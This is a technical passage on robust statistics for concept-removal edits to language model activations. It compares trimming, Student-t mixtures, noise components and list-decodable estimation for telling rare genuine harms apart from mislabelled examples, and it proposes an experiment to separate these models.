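Methods that protect an edit from bad data can also make it miss a rare kind of harm, because a small group of genuine examples can look just like a small group of wrong ones. In the 80/20 example, the same 20% of vectors at (0, 4) could come from threats, which the edit should remove, or from news reports about violence that annotators mislabelled as harmful, which it should leave alone.

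If both clusters are tight, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and a mean that drops the most distant 20% all give (4, 0). Projecting out that direction moves the large cluster to the origin and leaves the small one where it was. This is the right edit if the small cluster consists of news reports, but it removes too little if the cluster consists of threats.

Suppose that each coordinate has variance 1 around these points and that harmful and harmless text are equally common. After the projection, the best classifier calls a text harmful if its second coordinate is above 2. It is right 59.5% of the time, a leakage of 9.5 points. This average is a poor guide to how well it detects either kind of harmful text, because it recognises 98% of the threats but only 2% of the rest.

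Projecting out the direction of the ordinary mean barely brings the small cluster closer to the origin and leaves the large one 1.0 away, so the mean is not a safe compromise. To clear both, an edit has to target the small cluster separately. If that cluster turns out to be news reports, projecting out both directions deletes the second coordinate from every input, including harmless ones. A gated edit, like the one by Gong and colleagues, would mostly limit the damage to inputs near (0, 4).

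Statisticians who study clustering have the same problem. In *Choice of trimming proportion and number of clusters in robust clustering*, García-Escudero, Hennig and colleagues (2023) argue that you can't tell from the data alone whether a small group is a cluster or a set of outliers. The user has to decide how small or spread out a group can be and still count as a cluster.

### Student-t mixtures

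A robust mixture model is designed to represent several clusters while limiting the influence of vectors that fit none of them. Peel and McLachlan (2000), in *Robust mixture modelling using the t distribution*, replace each Gaussian component with a multivariate Student's t distribution. To generate a vector from one component, we draw a positive number u with mean 1, then draw the vector from a Gaussian with covariance Σ/u. An occasional small u produces a distant vector. The degrees of freedom, ν, control how often this happens. Small values of ν give heavy tails, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as ν grows.

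Fitting the mixture means repeating three steps:

1. Assign. For each vector, compute the probability τ that it came from each component.
2. Weight. For each vector and component, compute

   u = (ν + d) / (ν + D²), where D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far h lies from the component's centre relative to the component's spread.
3. The update step sets each component's share to its average τ, and its mean to the average of all the vectors weighted by τu. It updates the covariance with the same weights, and estimates ν again if it isn't fixed.

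As a vector moves further away, its influence on the mean falls towards zero, while its influence on the covariance stays bounded but does not disappear.

Peel and McLachlan tested this on five body measurements from 50 male and 50 female crabs. They fitted a Gaussian mixture and a t mixture, each with two components, without using the crabs' sexes, then checked how well the clusters matched the sexes. The Gaussian mixture misplaced 19% of the crabs and the t mixture 18%. They then changed the rear width of a single crab. When they changed it by 10 millimetres or more in either direction, the Gaussian mixture's error rose to between 47% and 50%, about as bad as guessing, while the t mixture's error stayed at 19% or 20%. For some of these changes, the Gaussian mixture used one of its two components for the altered crab alone.

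Choosing the number of components from the data does not fully solve the problem. In another test, Peel and McLachlan scattered 50 random points around three clusters with 100 points in total. The Bayesian information criterion and two other methods all selected four Gaussian components. The fourth was fitted to the random points, but the noise still distorted the clusters. *Robust Bayesian Mixture Modelling* also describes outliers as a known cause of too many components. In a safety edit, a spurious component would get its own shift or direction, so the edit could alter text unrelated to the concept.

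### Noise components and trimming

Another approach is to add a noise component. Its density is uniform across the region the data occupy, so it accounts for vectors that are unlikely under every cluster. This works well if the outliers are scattered evenly, as they were in Peel and McLachlan's test, but less well if they follow some other pattern.

Trimming discards outliers altogether. In the version that Trapote, García-Escudero and Mayo-Iscar (2026), in *Extending TCLUST to higher dimensions*, describe for mixtures, we choose in advance what share of the vectors to discard. We then look for the mixture and the set R of retained vectors that maximise

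Σ_{i in R} log [ Σₖ πₖ φ(hᵢ; μₖ, Σₖ) ]

where πₖ is the share of component k and φ is the Gaussian density. In practice, an algorithm fits the mixture, drops the vectors with the lowest density, and repeats. It also has to limit the ratio between the largest and smallest variances. Otherwise a component could shrink onto a single vector and make the likelihood infinite.

Trimming removes a larger share of a small cluster than of a large one. At the same distance from its centre, a vector in the 20% cluster has a quarter of the density of one in the 80% cluster. If we know the true mixture in the two-dimensional example and trim the 10% of vectors with the lowest density, we lose about 6% of the large cluster and 25% of the small one. So even a robust mixture that includes both clusters may give the rare one too little weight.

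The share of points to trim and the number of clusters also depend on each other. García-Escudero and colleagues plot the best trimmed likelihood for each combination to see how much an extra cluster improves the fit. In the 80/20 example, a second cluster improves the fit greatly without trimming, but one cluster is enough when 20% of the points are trimmed. Both solutions are sensible, and they lead to different edits. García-Escudero and colleagues use simulations to produce a short list of solutions, but the user still has to choose between them.

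### Robust weights in high dimensions

A Student-t fit can give very little weight to the small cluster in two dimensions but not in 4,096. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1. In d dimensions, the squared distance D² from the centre of the large cluster is typically d for a vector in that cluster and d + 32 for one in the small cluster, because the centres are √32 apart.

With ν = 4, a vector at the typical distance gets a weight of 1 in any number of dimensions. In two dimensions, a vector in the small cluster gets a weight of 6/38, or 0.16, so the cluster's share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 4%. In 20 dimensions the weight is 0.43, and in 4,096 dimensions it is 0.99, so a single t component would give almost the ordinary mean. A vector in 4,096 dimensions has to lie twice as far from the centre as a typical one to get a weight of 0.25.

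Trimming by distance or density has the same difficulty. In 4,096 dimensions, D² varies with a standard deviation of about 91 within the large cluster, so an extra 32 hardly stands out. Adding a noise component doesn't help much either. If the data span six standard deviations in each coordinate, the noise density exceeds the Gaussian density only for vectors whose distance from the centre is more than about 1.3 times the typical distance.

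Peel and McLachlan note that t components give less extreme assignment probabilities than Gaussians, which might make routing more cautious, but this advantage also disappears in high dimensions. For a typical vector in one of two equally common clusters √32 apart, the odds in favour of the right cluster are about 9 million to 1 with Gaussians. With t components and ν = 4, the odds are about 250 to 1 in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions they are almost the same as with Gaussians.

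These calculations assume that we know the covariance. If we estimate it from fewer examples than dimensions, the weights stop working altogether. The covariance then has no inverse, and with a pseudo-inverse every one of n linearly independent examples lies at exactly the same distance:

D² = n − 1

Even the most extreme corrupted example is no further out than any other, so every example gets the same weight. A developer therefore has to reduce the dimension or restrict the covariance before a robust fit can identify anything.

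Trapote and colleagues say that TCLUST, a widely used trimmed clustering method, becomes less satisfactory at around 8 or 10 dimensions because it has too many parameters to estimate and depends too much on its random starting point. They propose giving each cluster a few main directions with their own variances and a single variance for all the other directions. With 10 main directions in 4,096 dimensions, describing a cluster's mean and covariance then takes about 45,000 numbers instead of 8.4 million.

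They also warn that reducing the dimension with principal components before clustering can distort the clusters, especially rare ones. A cluster with 2% of the vectors, 4 units from the rest, adds only about 0.3 to the variance along the line joining the two. Principal components could easily drop that direction in favour of others with more variance but no clusters. It would be safer to add directions along which known kinds of harm differ, estimated from separate examples.

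### How mixture fits break down

Hennig (2004), in *Breakdown points for maximum likelihood estimators of location-scale mixtures*, asks how many added points can ruin a mixture fit. If the number of components is fixed, one sufficiently extreme point can capture a component, and two points far from each other can capture two. This holds for Gaussian mixtures, t mixtures and Gaussian mixtures with a noise component. In the last case, a very distant point stretches the range of the data, which makes the noise density too small to prevent this.

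However, the point may have to be extremely far away. Hennig took 25 values around 0 and 25 around 5, both with a standard deviation of about 1, and fitted two components. The table shows roughly how far out a single extra value had to be before the fit gave it its own component and merged the other 50 values into one cluster.

| Model | Position of the extra value |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 15.2 |
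| t mixture, ν = 3 | 800 |
| t mixture, ν = 1 | 3.8 million |
| Gaussian mixture with a noise component | 35 million |

So robust mixtures protect well against any outlier we are likely to see in activations, although in theory they break down just as easily. Hennig also proposes fixing the noise density in advance so that outliers can't change it. In this example, the fit then withstood two extreme values at 50 but broke down with three. In *Robust improper maximum likelihood*, Coretto and Hennig (2014) later developed a way to choose that density from the data by making the part that isn't noise look as Gaussian as possible.

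If the Bayesian information criterion chooses the number of components, distant outliers can get their own components and not distort the fit to the other data. In Hennig's example with two clusters, it would take more than 650,000 gross outliers to break the Gaussian fit. But adding only 13 values, evenly spaced between 1.8 and 3.2, made the criterion merge the clusters. Borderline comments could likewise cause two kinds of toxicity to be merged. The fit can also become impractical to find. For three clusters of 300 points and 100 widely scattered outliers, the best solution has 103 components, and the usual algorithms would probably miss it.

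Another of Hennig's examples, closer to the problem of rare harms, has 45 values around 0 and only 5 around 5. An ordinary Gaussian mixture, which is not robust to outliers, gave the five values their own component. With a noise component added, the best fit had one Gaussian and classified the five values as noise. A t mixture with ν = 1 put all 50 values in a single component. If those five values were threats, neither robust model would have identified them as a cluster.

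The small cluster was fragile under the Gaussian mixture too. Adding six exact duplicates of three of its members split it into several components. Datasets built from templates can contain many near-identical prompts, so a developer should remove duplicates before fitting a mixture.

### Several candidate means

If we don't know which group is right, we can ask an algorithm for several possible means instead of one, which is known as list-decodable estimation. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that this is possible even if most of the data are wrong. Suppose that only a share p of the examples comes from the intended distribution, whose variance is at most σ² in every direction. The paper's algorithm returns a list of order 1/p candidates, at least one of which lies within about σ/√p of the true mean, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

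List-decodable mean estimation suits clustered data because, as *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) points out, each real cluster is an equally valid answer. With p = 0.2, the list for the 80/20 example must contain candidates near (4, 0) and (0, 4). But even ignoring constants, the guarantee allows an error of about 2.2 standard deviations, which is more than half the distance from either cluster to the origin. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) gives the first guarantee of a much smaller error for Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions, using a list whose length does not depend on the dimension.

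Real groups can be smaller than the total amount of bad data. Dmitriev, Buhai and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups*, show that the list then has to be longer than the number of real groups. If there are k groups, the smallest has a share w, and outliers make up a share ε, then the outliers can imitate ε/w groups of that size. The list therefore needs at least

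k + ε/w

candidates. With three kinds of harm, the rarest at 2%, and 10% bad data, that is eight. Their algorithm comes close to this length for well-separated groups. But its guarantee for Gaussian data requires a number of examples that grows with a high power of the dimension, so it is a better guide to what a developer should look for than a practical tool for 4,096-dimensional activations.

Removing all eight directions would probably do a lot of damage, so a long list isn't enough by itself. Charikar and colleagues suggest using a few carefully checked examples to choose among the candidates. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the list. However, their setting has one correct answer, whereas several kinds of harm can be real at once, so a developer has to check every candidate separately.

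The simplest check is to read some examples from each cluster. If 20 randomly chosen examples from a cluster are all harmful, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the cluster's labels are wrong. Checking eight clusters this way would take 160 examples. A random sample of 160 from the whole class would include only about three from a cluster with 2% of the data.

Vectors from outside the harmful class may also help. If many texts with a neutral label lie near (0, 4), the harmful labels there are probably wrong. But this check will miss the error if annotators labelled every news report about violence as harmful, because the neutral class won't contain any.

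When doubts remain, the decision depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that the cluster is real harm, U the cost of leaving real harm in place and O the cost of removing harmless content. Editing the cluster is better if

qU > (1 − q)O

If under-removal would do nine times as much harm as over-removal, a developer should edit the cluster whenever q is above 10%. A developer who uses an automatic trimming rule is in effect making this choice without considering either harm.

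### Comparing the four models

The table shows how an edit would probably fail with each way of modelling the harmful class. It assumes there are enough examples and few enough dimensions for each fit to work. Entries marked "tested" have some experimental support, and the others follow from the calculations and examples above.

| Departure from one Gaussian | Ordinary mean | Robust single centre | Gaussian mixture | Robust mixture |
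|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine extremes in all directions | Noisy direction, causing both failures | Smaller errors | May use a component for the extremes and over-remove | Smaller errors |
| A genuine rare cluster | Under-removes, mostly in the rare cluster | Under-removes the rare cluster | Removes both clusters (tested) | Removes both, unless it discards or absorbs the rare one |
| A compact group of wrong examples | Wrong direction, causing both failures (tested) | Mostly correct if it finds the right group (tested) | Over-removes | Over-removes, unless it discards the group |
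| Random text in both classes | Shift too weak (tested) | Nearly correct (tested) | Extra components, but little harm if their shift is near zero | Nearly correct |

The second and third rows describe the same geometry, but a different model is better in each. A robust mixture can be right in both only if it keeps genuine groups and discards wrong ones, and it can't distinguish them by their size and distance.

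The tests are also less direct than they may appear from the table. Anderson and colleagues steered models towards behaviours instead of erasing those behaviours, and their robust centre was less reliable when the two behaviours were closely related. Gong and colleagues compared their mixture with an ordinary LoRA on removal but not on damage.

Nobody seems to have compared an ordinary Gaussian mixture with a robust one in a safety edit. Abdullaev and colleagues use k-means, which does not account for outliers, and Gong and colleagues use an ordinary Gaussian mixture. Anderson and Phillips tested robust means on clustered data, but not robust mixtures.

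### An experiment to separate the models

A direct comparison would need two training sets that look alike to a clustering algorithm but call for different edits. It could work as follows:

1. Build the data. Start with insults whose labels people have checked. In one set, add genuine threats. In the other, add news reports about violence and label them as harmful. Choose the threats and reports so that both groups have about the same size, spread and distance from the insults in the model's activations.
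2. Fit the models. Use the same reduced space for an ordinary mean, a robust centre, a Gaussian mixture and robust mixtures with t components, a noise component or trimming. Turn each fit into the same kind of edit, with the same routing rule for the mixtures.
3. Measure leakage by cluster. Train a new probe to distinguish insults from neutral text and another to distinguish threats from neutral text. An overall figure could hide a rare group that is still easy to recognise.
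4. Measure damage. Test whether the edited model can still recognise and summarise news reports about violence, as well as whether it still does well on general benchmarks. Compare the models' leakage at equal damage.
5. Add label audits. Repeat the fits after people have checked 100 labels, chosen either at random or equally from each cluster. Drop a cluster if most of its checked labels are wrong.

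The rare group's share of the training data should vary from about 2% to 20%, since a robust fit may keep a large group and discard a small one. The test set needs extra threats regardless of that share, because with only 20, the standard error of the fraction a probe recognises could be as large as 11 percentage points. With 200, it would be at most 3.5 points.

Without an audit, we should expect the Gaussian mixture to do best when the small group consists of threats, and the robust centre to do best when it consists of news reports. Once people have audited the clusters and removed the wrong one, a Gaussian mixture should do well on both sets. A robust mixture might then still help with scattered errors inside the remaining clusters. It would be more surprising if a robust mixture did well on both sets without an audit. That would mean wrong labels leave some trace in the activations besides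 the group's size and position, and the trace would be worth identifying.
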